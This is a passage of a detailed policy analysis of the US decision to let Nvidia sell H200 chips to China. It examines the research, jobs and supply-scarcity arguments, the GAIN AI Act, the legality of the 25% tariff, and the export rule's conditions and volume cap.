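The China figures cover all of Nvidia's products, including those for gaming, and count customers by where they are headquartered, so they can include chips that a Chinese company uses abroad. This helps explain how Nvidia earned $19.7 billion from Chinese customers in a year when, by Huang's account, its share of the Chinese AI chip market fell to zero.

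Fiscal 2026 was close to a natural test of the argument. According to Nvidia's annual report, its revenue from China fell by $5.4 billion, and it took a $4.5 billion charge after the US government restricted the H20. Nvidia still raised its research spending by 43%, because sales elsewhere grew much faster than sales in China shrank.

Nvidia had even more money to spare in 2026. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to April lists $6.3 billion of research spending, up 58% from a year earlier, and $20.2 billion of share buybacks. In the quarter to October, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses, which include research. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, with none from data-center processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).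 Nvidia can therefore pay for any research it thinks worthwhile.

Nvidia did lose a lot of revenue when it lost Chinese customers. If China's share of revenue had stayed at 19% in fiscal 2026, and sales elsewhere had been the same, Nvidia's revenue would have been about $27 billion higher. Nvidia spent 8.6% of its revenue on research that year. At that rate, the extra revenue would have added about $2.3 billion to research, an eighth of the actual research budget. This probably overstates the effect on research, since Nvidia could already have spent another $2.3 billion on it and chose to buy back shares instead.

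A better version of the research argument is about incentives rather than cash. Designing a chip costs roughly the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so a larger market makes more designs worth paying for. This is a good reason to want access to China in general, but a weaker reason to sell the H200, because Nvidia finished designing that chip years ago and the January rule keeps its newest designs out of China. Nvidia can still expect to earn something from a new chip in China once the chip is old enough for a license, but that would add only modestly to what Nvidia earns from it elsewhere.

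Nvidia also did not fall behind technically. By November 2026 it was shipping servers with its new Rubin chips to Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and other customers. One year is too short to rule out slower harm, and Huang's warnings are mostly about the long run. But his fear that Huawei will grow strong in a protected home market is about Huawei's revenue, not Nvidia's, so it is part of the dependence argument and has the same weaknesses.

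### How many of the jobs are American

Most of the physical work of making an H200 happens in Asia. As Patel described the process to Huang, Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, which makes the processors and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Another company in Taiwan then assembles the finished racks. Of these manufacturers, only Micron is American. Making another million H200s for China would therefore mainly create work for factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

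Nvidia's American jobs are largely in design, software and management and are well paid, so the first half of Nvidia's claim fairly describes the company. Nvidia reported that $5.1 billion of its $10.4 billion in long-lived assets, which include buildings and equipment, was in the United States in January 2026. But a company does not need many more designers to sell more of a chip it has already designed. Extra H200 sales would mostly bring extra profit, which would go to shareholders and, through taxes, to the government.

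The claim about manufacturing is weaker still. Huang told Patel that he wanted to bring chipmaking, packaging and computer assembly back to the United States, and Nvidia could use its profits from China to help pay for that. But the January rule does not require it to, and Nvidia does not need Chinese revenue to build factories, since it spends more than $20 billion a quarter on share buybacks. The rule does require a laboratory in the United States to test the chips, which creates some American work, but testing is a small part of making a chip.

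A full count would also include jobs the sales might put at risk. On ChinaTalk, Alperovitch argued that computing power would help Chinese companies compete with American ones in industries such as cars and energy. Nobody has reliably estimated these losses, or the number of jobs Nvidia says it would support.

### Where Nvidia's interest and the national interest part

Nvidia and the United States both gain if a Chinese company buys an H200 instead of a Huawei chip and no American buyer goes without a chip as a result. Their interests differ over how the company uses the H200. The government has to care whether the company uses it to recommend videos or to build a model that competes with OpenAI's, while Nvidia earns the same amount either way.

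Patel and Huang spent much of their conversation on this point. Patel argued that any additional computing power would help China train better models and run more copies of them, including models that find security flaws in software. Huang wanted him to acknowledge in return that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial". Patel would not, because the harm from customers' use of the chips could outweigh the benefit of selling them. Any additional sale benefits Nvidia financially, but it benefits the country only if it does no large harm to anyone else.

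American companies in the higher layers of Huang's cake may bear some of those costs. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, said the sales mostly benefited Nvidia, while American cloud companies and AI developers would face a powerful new competitor for a limited supply of chips. Huang made the reverse argument to Patel while they were discussing Anthropic, whose chief executive supports export controls. He said restricting sales gave up a whole market "for the benefit of one company". Huang is right that AI developers also have a commercial interest in the controls, which make it harder for their Chinese rivals to get chips. But many American companies build or use AI models, so Anthropic is far from the only one that benefits when the US stays ahead in them.

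Nvidia also wants Chinese customers for a reason that has little to do with American leadership. Patel said the five biggest cloud companies provide 60% of its revenue, and several of them are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. Alperovitch thinks this is why Nvidia has pushed so hard for China and the Middle East. New customers there would make the company less dependent on Google, Amazon and Microsoft. That would benefit Nvidia's shareholders, but it matters much less to the United States whether Google runs its models on Nvidia's chips or its own, since both companies are American.

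The blogger Zvi wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang was "doubtless talking his agenda and book". That is a good reason to check Huang's factual claims, but it does not make them false.

### Whether a sale to China costs an American buyer a chip

Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand. In November 2025, less than three weeks before Trump approved the H200 sales, Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out", according to StorageNewsletter's *Nvidia* (2025). The H200 is a GPU, or graphics processing unit. In April he told Patel that demand still exceeded the world's supply. If Nvidia makes a chip for a Chinese customer under these conditions, it may be using production that would otherwise have served an American one. American companies accounted for 69% of its revenue in fiscal 2026.

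Alperovitch said US government agencies had told him they could not get enough chips, and he called it self-defeating to send part of a limited supply to a rival. Huang told Patel that Nvidia does not raise its prices when demand goes up. If so, Chinese orders would lengthen the queue for chips without raising Nvidia's prices, and Nvidia would decide who had to wait.

Scarcity is also a problem for the competition argument. If Nvidia can already sell everything it makes, a Chinese order mostly replaces another order and adds little revenue for research or jobs. If Nvidia can increase production to meet Chinese demand, it earns more and American buyers lose nothing. Both the economic benefit and the effect on American buyers therefore depend on whether H200s for China add to Nvidia's total output.

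Nvidia said licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply American customers. The January rule requires exporters to certify something similar. Huang told Patel that American AI labs were the first to hear about Nvidia's newest products and had the "first chance to buy" them. Trump had said in December that American customers were already moving to Blackwell and would then move to Rubin, according to the German broadcaster DW.

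Nvidia's stronger reply is about electricity. Huang said the United States was short of energy, so its data centers needed chips that did the most work per watt. China has plenty of electricity and can use older, less efficient chips. On this view, an American company with a fixed power supply would rather wait for a Blackwell chip than fill its data center with H200s, so it would lose little if Nvidia sold the H200s to China.

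But people outside China still wanted H200s. In January, Huang said at the Consumer Electronics Show that demand from China and the rest of the world was driving up the price of renting them from cloud companies. Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China with some conditions* (2026) also reports him saying that Nvidia was increasing H200 production. The rising prices suggest that H200s were still useful to customers who couldn't get newer chips, and the increased production meant Nvidia wasn't just clearing out old stock.

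Making H200s reduces the supply of newer chips only if both need the same parts or manufacturing capacity. An H200 needs a processor that TSMC makes on a silicon wafer, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join the two. TSMC makes Rubin's processors with its 3-nanometer process and the H200's with an older one, so the two chips do not directly compete for wafers. Patel cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that AI would take 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer production in 2026 and 86% in 2027, but H200 sales would do little to worsen that shortage. Huang said packaging had also become less of a problem by April, after two years of rapid expansion.

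Blackwell chips compete more closely with the H200 for manufacturing capacity and memory. TSMC makes them with a process closely related to the H200's, and both use the same generation of high-bandwidth memory, HBM3E. The B200, a Blackwell chip, contains two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the H200's single processor, and has 180 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H200's 141. These figures and the chips' 8-bit speeds can be used to estimate what Nvidia gives up when it makes H200s instead of B200s.

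| Input in short supply | H200s that need as much of it as three B200s | Computing power of those H200s compared with three B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | about 6 | 88% |
| Memory | about 4 | 59% |

If wafer supply limits chip production, American buyers lose slightly more computing power than China gains. If memory supply does, they lose about 70% more than China gains, because the H200 provides much less computing power than the B200 for the same amount of memory. These are upper estimates, since they assume that Nvidia would otherwise have made B200s and sold them all to American buyers.

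The total effect would still be fairly small, because two million H200s would have less than 9% of the computing power that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to produce in 2026. Sales on that scale could affect an American company at the back of the queue, but they would not leave the United States without chips.

The shortage may also be temporary, as Huang expects. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, which suggests that it was securing much more capacity. Orders from China could help persuade suppliers to expand, and American buyers would eventually benefit from the larger supply. But new factories take time to build, and until they open, making an H200 for China probably uses wafers or memory that another customer wanted. The objection is weaker for H200s that Nvidia already had in stock, because selling them requires no new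 wafers or memory. Even so, rising rents suggest that Nvidia could have sold those chips elsewhere.

### The GAIN AI Act

Before Trump approved the H200 sales, Congress considered a bill to address the scarcity problem directly. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act (GAIN AI Act), introduced by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have made chipmakers give American customers priority over buyers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate passed it 77 to 20 in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version of the defense bill did not include it.

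Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, and Amazon later did too. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* called this a rare public split between Nvidia and two of its largest customers. Both companies would have moved up the queue for Nvidia's chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued on behalf of other buyers. Its *Senate passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* cited regular backlogs at American companies and noted that in late 2024 customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead.

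Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, opposed the act, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025). The White House opposed it too. In September, Sacks asked Senate Republicans to drop it. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration was concerned the act would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American technology and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China. In November, White House officials were urging Congress to reject it.

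Some think tanks also criticized the GAIN AI Act. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compared it to the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which would have limited AI chip exports worldwide but was rescinded by Trump's officials before it took effect. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that the act could damage the leadership it was supposed to protect.

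The critics reasonably worried that a rule putting American customers first could become a ban on sales to China, because when chips are scarce, an American customer is nearly always waiting for some. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) described the likely effect on Nvidia and AMD in similar terms. But this objection is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's assurance about supply. If the company had enough chips for its American customers, a requirement to serve them first would have blocked few sales. Nvidia could still have objected to the paperwork and delay, or worried that American companies would place orders just to keep chips from Chinese rivals.

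Lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defense bill in early December. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported this on December 3, five days before Trump announced the H200 decision. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported that lawmakers were already working on another bill, the Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Act, which would write the existing limits on chip sales to China into law. The January rule kept a weaker form of the GAIN AI Act's idea, requiring exporters to certify that American supply is sufficient but giving American customers no right to buy the chips first.

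## The government's 25% share of sales

Trump's claim that H200 sales would benefit American taxpayers rests mainly on the 25% share. The US government receives money if Chinese companies buy the chips, so this argument doesn't require predictions about Huawei or Nvidia's research, as the arguments about dependence and competition do.

### What officials said

Many news reports in January 2026 said the government would get a "cut" of the sales. In these reports, the word is the reporters' own, not a quotation from an official. One example is the Financial Times story *US government to take 25% cut of AMD, NVIDIA AI sales* (Williams, Acton and colleagues, 2026). Lawyers also used the word, as in Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026).

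"Cut" is a fair paraphrase of how Trump described the government's share. "We're going to be making 25% of the sale of those chips, basically," he told reporters on January 14, according to Transport Topics' *Trump Backs Nvidia Deal With China, Adds Chip Tariff*. Williams and colleagues also quote him as saying that the United States was "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value", which he called "a very good deal".

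On paper, the government charges a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, rather than taking a share of Nvidia's revenue. Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, said the tariff would apply only to chips passing through the country on their way abroad, not to those staying for domestic use, according to Transport Topics.

### How the tariff collects the share

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January rule discourages Nvidia from shipping it directly from there to China. Gibson Dunn's *Trump administration new tariffs on and export licensing requirements for advanced semiconductors* explains that case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States. BIS still applies a policy of denial to shipments from one foreign country to another. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before they go to China.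 Nvidia therefore has to bring them into the United States first.

When it does, it owes the tariff that Trump imposed on January 14 in Proclamation 11002, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Trump acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust" imports that the commerce secretary finds to threaten national security. Lutnick sent Trump his findings on December 22, two weeks after Trump had announced the 25% share. They were about American dependence on foreign factories. Lutnick found that the United States consumes roughly a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs.

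The tariff itself is much narrower than that problem. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, it covers only chips in two performance ranges, and products that contain them:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with a memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

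The H200 falls in the first range. White & Case infers that the tariff is aimed at the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Blackwell chips such as the B200 are too powerful for either range, and the H20 is far too weak.

Almost any use of an H200 in the United States is exempt from the tariff. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. Lutnick can also exempt any other use that he thinks strengthens the US technology supply chain. Nvidia would still owe 25% on an H200 bound for Shanghai.

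The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim under US customs law when they re-export goods. Otherwise, Nvidia could have claimed its money back once the chips left for China. The think tank CNAS concluded in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that the rule and the proclamation together amount to a 25% export fee.

Trade figures fit that description. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers paid little or none of the duty on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026. Hsiao attributes this to the exemption for data centers. The performance ranges probably mattered too, because Blackwell chips would have fallen outside them even without an exemption.

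### How much money the share could raise

An H200 costs Chinese customers about $27,000, according to press reports. The table applies the 25% rate to that price, to reported orders for two million chips, and to the licensed sales Nvidia disclosed in November, as reported in Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

| Sales | Value | Duty at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| One H200 | $27,000 | up to $6,750 |
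| Two million H200s | $54 billion | up to $13.5 billion |
| Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion | about $600 million |

These sums assume that the duty falls on the full sale price. Customs officers charge it on the import value, which could be lower if Nvidia imports the chips before selling them to the final customer. If the import value were $20,000, for example, the duty would be $5,000, or 18.5% of a $27,000 sale. The $600 million is estimated from Nvidia's sales rather than from government receipts, and it also assumes that all the Hopper products were H200s.

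Even the largest of these figures is small compared with federal revenue. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the fee would raise $6.5 billion, or 0.13% of US tax revenue. $13.5 billion would be 0.27% of tax revenue, or about $40 per American, and $600 million would be about 0.01%, or less than $2 each.

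### Who bears the cost

The importer pays the duty to customs, but Nvidia can try to recover it by raising its price. Suppose Nvidia would charge $27,000 without a tariff, and customs calculates the duty on the price the customer pays.

| Who bears the duty | Price to the buyer | Duty | What Nvidia keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $27,000 | $6,750 | $20,250 |
| Both | $30,000 | $7,500 | $22,500 |
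| The buyer | $36,000 | $9,000 | $27,000 |

Nvidia would have to raise its price by a third to pass on the whole duty, because the government also takes 25% of the increase.

Nvidia warned that it might not be able to "pass along all or any" of the earlier fee on the H20, according to Dong (2026), *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*. Dong expects Chinese companies to accept the extra cost to get better chips. China's shortage of AI chips supports her view, since buyers had few alternatives. Nvidia could also sell H200s in other countries without paying the tariff, so it had little reason to accept $20,250 from a Chinese customer if someone else would pay more. But competition from Huawei limits how much Nvidia could charge, since an H200 at $36,000 would cost more than twice as much as Huawei's 910C, which sold for about $16,000.

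Whoever pays the government's share, it weakens one of the other two arguments for the sales. If Chinese buyers pay, American chips become more expensive relative to Huawei's, which weakens the dependence argument. The Tax Policy Center similarly said that the 15% fee on the H20 would make American chips less competitive than they would be in an open market. If Nvidia pays, it has less money for research and jobs, which weakens the competition argument. Neither effect is likely to be large while chips are scarce and Nvidia has billions to spare for stock buybacks.

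Routing the chips through the United States to collect the share may also put off customers. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* reports, citing Reuters' sources, that officials in Beijing worried that someone could tamper with the chips there. If that worry led China to buy fewer H200s, it also reduced the government's revenue from the share.

### From the 15% deal to the 25% tariff

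What happened with the H20 helps explain the detour. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. "We negotiated a little deal," Trump said (Fortune, *We negotiated a little deal*, 2025). Dong quotes him as saying he wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something" in return for the licenses.

Two laws posed obstacles to the government's share of sales. The Constitution's Export Clause bars the federal government from taxing goods that are exported "from any State". The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licenses, bans fees "in connection with" the handling of a license application. Thea Kendler, a former export-control official, called the legal authority for the deal "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US cut of chip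 export revenue to China raises legal questions* (2025). In a September letter published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025), lawmakers told the administration that the payments violated both the Constitution and the statute.

The government could plausibly answer the constitutional objection by arguing that the H20s, which went to China from Taiwan, were not exported "from any State". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that this would weaken the constitutional case but pointed out that the ban on license fees would still apply.

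For the H200, the administration turned the payment into an import tariff. World Trade Scanner's *Trump Imposes Narrow 25% Tariff on A.I. Chips Re-Exported to China* calls this a "circuitous solution" to the ban on taxing exports and export licenses. Several industry executives told the Financial Times that the tariff was designed to protect the arrangement from legal challenges.

| | H20, August 2025 | H200, January 2026 |
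|---|---|---|
| Government's share | 15% of revenue | 25% duty on import value |
| Form of payment | Agreement with the company | Tariff under Section 232 |
| Route to China | From Taiwan | Through the United States |
| Conflict with the ban on license fees | Direct | Disputed, because the tariff is legally separate from the license |
| Conflict with the Export Clause | Weaker, because the chips never entered the United States | Stronger, because the chips leave from the United States |

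Switching from a promised payment to a tariff helped with one law, because a tariff is easier to separate from a license. It created more difficulty under the other, because the government had to bring the chips into the United States to charge the tariff, and chips shipped from there are exports from a State.

### Whether the tariff is legal

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) gives the most balanced account of the dispute and treats all three relevant legal questions as open.

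One legal question is whether Section 232 allows this tariff. The statute clearly allows tariffs in general. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a different law, on economic emergencies, does not authorize tariffs, and contrasted that law with Section 232, which does. But the president may use Section 232 only to adjust imports. Critics say this tariff leaves ordinary imports alone and falls on chips that enter the country only because the government requires it. The Congressional Research Service notes that one could describe this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", while the law permits imposing tariffs to adjust imports.

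Defenders can reply that the tariff might still apply to some chips for domestic use, and that Nvidia could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States. Courts have also traditionally given presidents some leeway under tariff laws. The argument about American production has some merit, since TSMC's Arizona plant began making Blackwell chips in October 2025. But Lutnick found that Americans rely too much on foreign chips, and a tariff that exempts nearly every chip Americans use does little to reduce that reliance.

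Whether the ban on license fees applies depends on the words "in connection with", which no court seems to have interpreted. The government can point out that the January rule contains no fee and the proclamation grants no license. ArentFox Schiff suggested that this separation might make the arrangement legal. Dong, who works for an advocacy group that encourages legal challenges of this kind, calls the separation "formal, not functional". In her view, the government has only moved collection of the money from the licensing office to customs.

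Under the Export Clause, the Supreme Court distinguishes general taxes from taxes on exporting. It has upheld a corporate income tax on a company that mainly exported, because the tax applied to all companies alike. It has struck down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exported goods, because nobody can export without the documents and the insurance is an integral part of exporting. The H200 tariff is formally a charge on importing, but it falls almost entirely on chips that are about to leave the country.

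The government may also charge exporters a "user fee" for services it provides, but the duty is unlikely to qualify because a user fee has to roughly match the service. If Nvidia doubled the H200's price, the duty would double even though testing and licensing the chip would cost the government no more. The administration does not appear to have argued that the duty is a user fee. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1998, when it struck down a charge on exporters that Congress had labeled a user fee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*

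The critics seem to have the better case. The government's defense depends on treating the tariff and the license as unrelated, but Trump described them as a single bargain, saying "we're allowing them to do it" and that the United States gets 25%. Dong cites Supreme Court precedent that a tax's practical effect matters more than its name. Still, judges are often reluctant to interfere in national security matters, and no earlier case closely resembles this one.

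A court may never decide the question. Nvidia has the most obvious right to sue, but if it won, the government could stop granting the licenses. Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs, including AI developers whose Chinese rivals get the chips, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and American buyers whose orders are delayed. She adds that states might sue because the duty reduces Nvidia's taxable profit. The Congressional Research Service was less sure in March 2026 that anyone would have standing, the legal right to bring a case. It described only one lawsuit, which two Nvidia shareholders had filed in Delaware in January. They cited the ban on license fees but asked only for access to company records, so a win would leave the tariff in place.

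Congress could settle part of the dispute by changing the statutes, for example to permit license fees or to forbid the arrangement. But it could not authorize a tax that violates the Export Clause.

### The July review

The proclamation required Lutnick to update Trump by July 1, 2026 on the market for data-center chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan (2026) reported on August 27 in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the administration had not published the results and that the data-center exemption was still in place. The proclamation did not require publication, so Trump may have received the update anyway.

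By then, the administration was considering a broader tariff. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* covered a report that the administration might scrap the exemption for data centers. In early September, Lutnick said a wider semiconductor tariff was coming, with relief for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. He told CNBC the administration was still working on it.

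Such a change would matter for the 25% share even if the rate on H200s stayed the same. If Nvidia also had to pay on chips for American data centers, the charge on chips for China would look much more like part of an ordinary import tariff, which would make it easier for the government to defend in court. But American companies would then pay more for chips.

### Whether the revenue is a reason to sell

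Critics object to the share on principle. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials worried about the government trading national security decisions for revenue. They noted that the United States had refused China's past attempts to bargain over export controls. Dong takes no position on whether the sales are wise, but argues that officials should base licensing decisions on security and foreign policy, not revenue.

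The objection that money cannot offset a security risk is mostly right. Safe and useful sales are worth allowing without a fee, and $6,750 a chip would not make up for seriously helping the Chinese military. The proclamation also does not set the money aside for enforcement or defense. The revenue could justify a sale only if the expected harm from each chip was slightly larger than the other benefits of selling it.

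Trump's remarks suggest a better defense, that the share is a condition of the sales and not the main reason for them. He said in January that the H200 was not America's best chip and that selling it was "in our best interest". On this view, the government has already judged the sales acceptable. Only the government can grant an export license, and Nvidia stood to earn billions from it, so it is reasonable for the public to receive part of the gain, much as it does when companies pay to drill for oil on federal land. Nvidia did not object in public, and said that Trump's policy "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America".

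This is a fair reason to charge Nvidia if the sales go ahead, but it doesn't justify allowing them, which is how Trump used it when he listed the benefit to taxpayers alongside jobs and manufacturing. The comparison with oil also has a weakness, because Congress authorized oil payments but has banned fees for export licenses.

The other worry is that earning money from each sale will make the government too willing to approve more. Trump's rates give this some support. He asked for 15% on the H20 and 25% on the much stronger H200, and in August 2025 he suggested a cut of 30% to 50% for a reduced version of Blackwell, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025). A critic could take these rates as evidence that the government would approve any chip for a large enough share of sales, though a defender could reply that riskier exports ought to be charged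 more.

Trump's decisions so far count against the critic. He refused to allow sales of the B30A in November 2025, although a larger share of a more expensive chip would have brought in more money. The sums are also too small to pressure the government much financially. The political temptation may be greater, since a president can present a payment from Nvidia as a deal he won for taxpayers, while any harm from the chips would be harder to see and might come years later.

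## The claim that sales under conditions are safe

The arguments about dependence, competition and revenue hold only if the United States can sell H200s to China without a serious security risk. The administration says the risk is small because the H200 is a generation old, Nvidia's better chips stay off limits and the government vets the buyers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the January rule, Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security", and that China would get the H200 only "under controlled conditions".

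BIS wrote in the rule that those conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply, and to keep chipmaking for China from taking production away from American users. By that standard, the sales are safe as long as the United States stays ahead. But a country can be well behind in total computing power and still have enough for a dangerous purpose, such as finding security flaws in American software. BIS therefore also restricted who may use the chips.

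The argument has three premises:

1. The H200s that China may buy are too few and too old to close the gap with the United States.
2. The approved buyers will keep the chips, and the models they train on them, away from the Chinese military.
3. If a buyer breaks its promises, the US government will find out and act.

### What exporters must certify

The January rule lists what exporters must certify to get case-by-case review, but it doesn't approve any sale. Without that certification, exporters still face a presumption of denial. BIS also lets them apply with a commitment to submit the certification before the chips leave the country.

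The chip itself must fall below two performance limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that do.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | about 6,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 |

The MI325X fits under the TPP limit by less than 1%, which suggests that BIS chose the limit with that chip in mind. Both limits apply to single chips and don't stop a buyer from connecting thousands of them. Exporters must report how fast a chip can exchange data with others, but BIS set no maximum. The 2022 controls were stricter about this speed, so Nvidia gave the A800 and H800 slower links.

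Exporters must also certify that sales to China won't delay any American order, existing or new, allowing for normal lead times. The sales can't divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The promise about delays covers all of an exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia has to consider its Blackwell customers too. Since Nvidia's chips are scarce, a strict reading would rule out almost any sale that required new production. But customers already wait months, so an exporter could count a long wait as part of "normal lead times." BIS also didn't mention high-bandwidth memory, although making H200s instead of B200s deprives American buyers of the most computing power when memory is scarce.

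Several conditions concern who uses the chips and for what. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence purposes, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No company on the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips over the internet, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, which could include most of a Chinese cloud company's customers.

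A buyer that rents out its chips must also agree not to transfer the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on them to anyone not disclosed on the license, unless BIS allows it. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba from training a model on H200s and releasing it for anyone to download, as Chinese developers often do. A company that keeps all its H200s for its own use doesn't appear to face the same restriction.

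Finally, an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test the chips in the United States, though it may test only a sample from each batch. BIS's press release described this as a check on "performance and security", but under the rule the laboratory only confirms that the chips are no more capable than the exporter stated. That would catch Nvidia shipping a faster chip than the one on the license, which was never the main worry, but it can't show who will use the chips in China.

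The rule limits case-by-case review to buyers located in China or Macau, which is hard to explain on security grounds. If a Chinese company wants H200s for its data center in Malaysia, BIS still applies a presumption of denial, even though American officials could probably inspect a building in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

### How the 50% cap works

The cap on volume is the most precise of the conditions. For each model of chip, it is:

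C ≤ 0.5 × U

where C is the combined TPP of the units exported to China and Macau, and U is the combined TPP of the units shipped to customers in the United States for use there. U covers the whole period from the chip's launch to the date of the license application. Every H200 has the same TPP, so the cap can be expressed in chips. To send one million H200s to China, Nvidia must already have shipped two million to American users. If it later ships another 100,000 to Americans, it can apply to send China another 50,000.

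Because the cap counts American H200 sales since the chip's launch, it is looser at first than it sounds. When the rule took effect, Nvidia could already count almost two years of those sales, and in principle it could send China half that many chips within a few months. During those months, China might receive more new H200s than the United States without anyone breaking the rule.

The cap gets tighter over time because American customers are moving to Blackwell and Rubin. Once they stop buying H200s, Nvidia's allowance for China stops growing. An annual cap of 50% would have spread the exports out more, but it would have fallen to zero when American purchases ended.

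The cap limits a chip's shipments to China to half of its American shipments, so it also prevents Nvidia from using the new policy to sell a chip designed only for China, as the H20 was.

However, each model has its own cap. Sales of the MI325X don't use up the H200's allowance, and any other model below the performance limits would get its own. BIS also doesn't count the chips that China makes, smuggles in or rents abroad. The House Select Committee's proposal to cap China's total computing power at 10% of America's would have been much harder to enforce, but it's closer to what BIS said it wanted to achieve.

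### How much computing power the sales could add

License records show the scale better than the cap does. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced their publication on November 19 in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips. BIS approved 879,868 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). An approval only permits a sale, and Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

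The table compares these numbers with 2026 production, which is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for China and 23 million for Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's figures. The table counts every chip as an H200, which slightly understates the total because the MI325X is about a third faster.

| Chips sold to China | Increase over China's own 2026 output | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
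| 879,868 (approved) | 80% | 4% |
| 1 million (requires 2 million shipped to US users) | 91% | 4% |
| 3.4 million (requested) | 309% | 15% |

These figures support both sides. If all the approved chips arrived, China would gain almost as much computing power as Huawei was expected to produce in 2026. Yet China would still be far behind, since Nvidia alone would make more than ten times as much as Chinese factories and the approved imports combined. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, told CNBC that the approvals were "not that many" and that BIS had granted only about one in four. But sales on the scale that companies requested would have roughly quadrupled the computing power China could add that year.

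National totals matter less, however, if a few companies hold most of the chips. Nvidia received approval to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). AMD received approval to sell 75,000 each to the ride-hailing company DiDi, the video company Kuaishou and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The repeated figure looks like a standard ceiling for each license. If so, ByteDance and Tencent could each get 150,000 chips by buying from both chipmakers.

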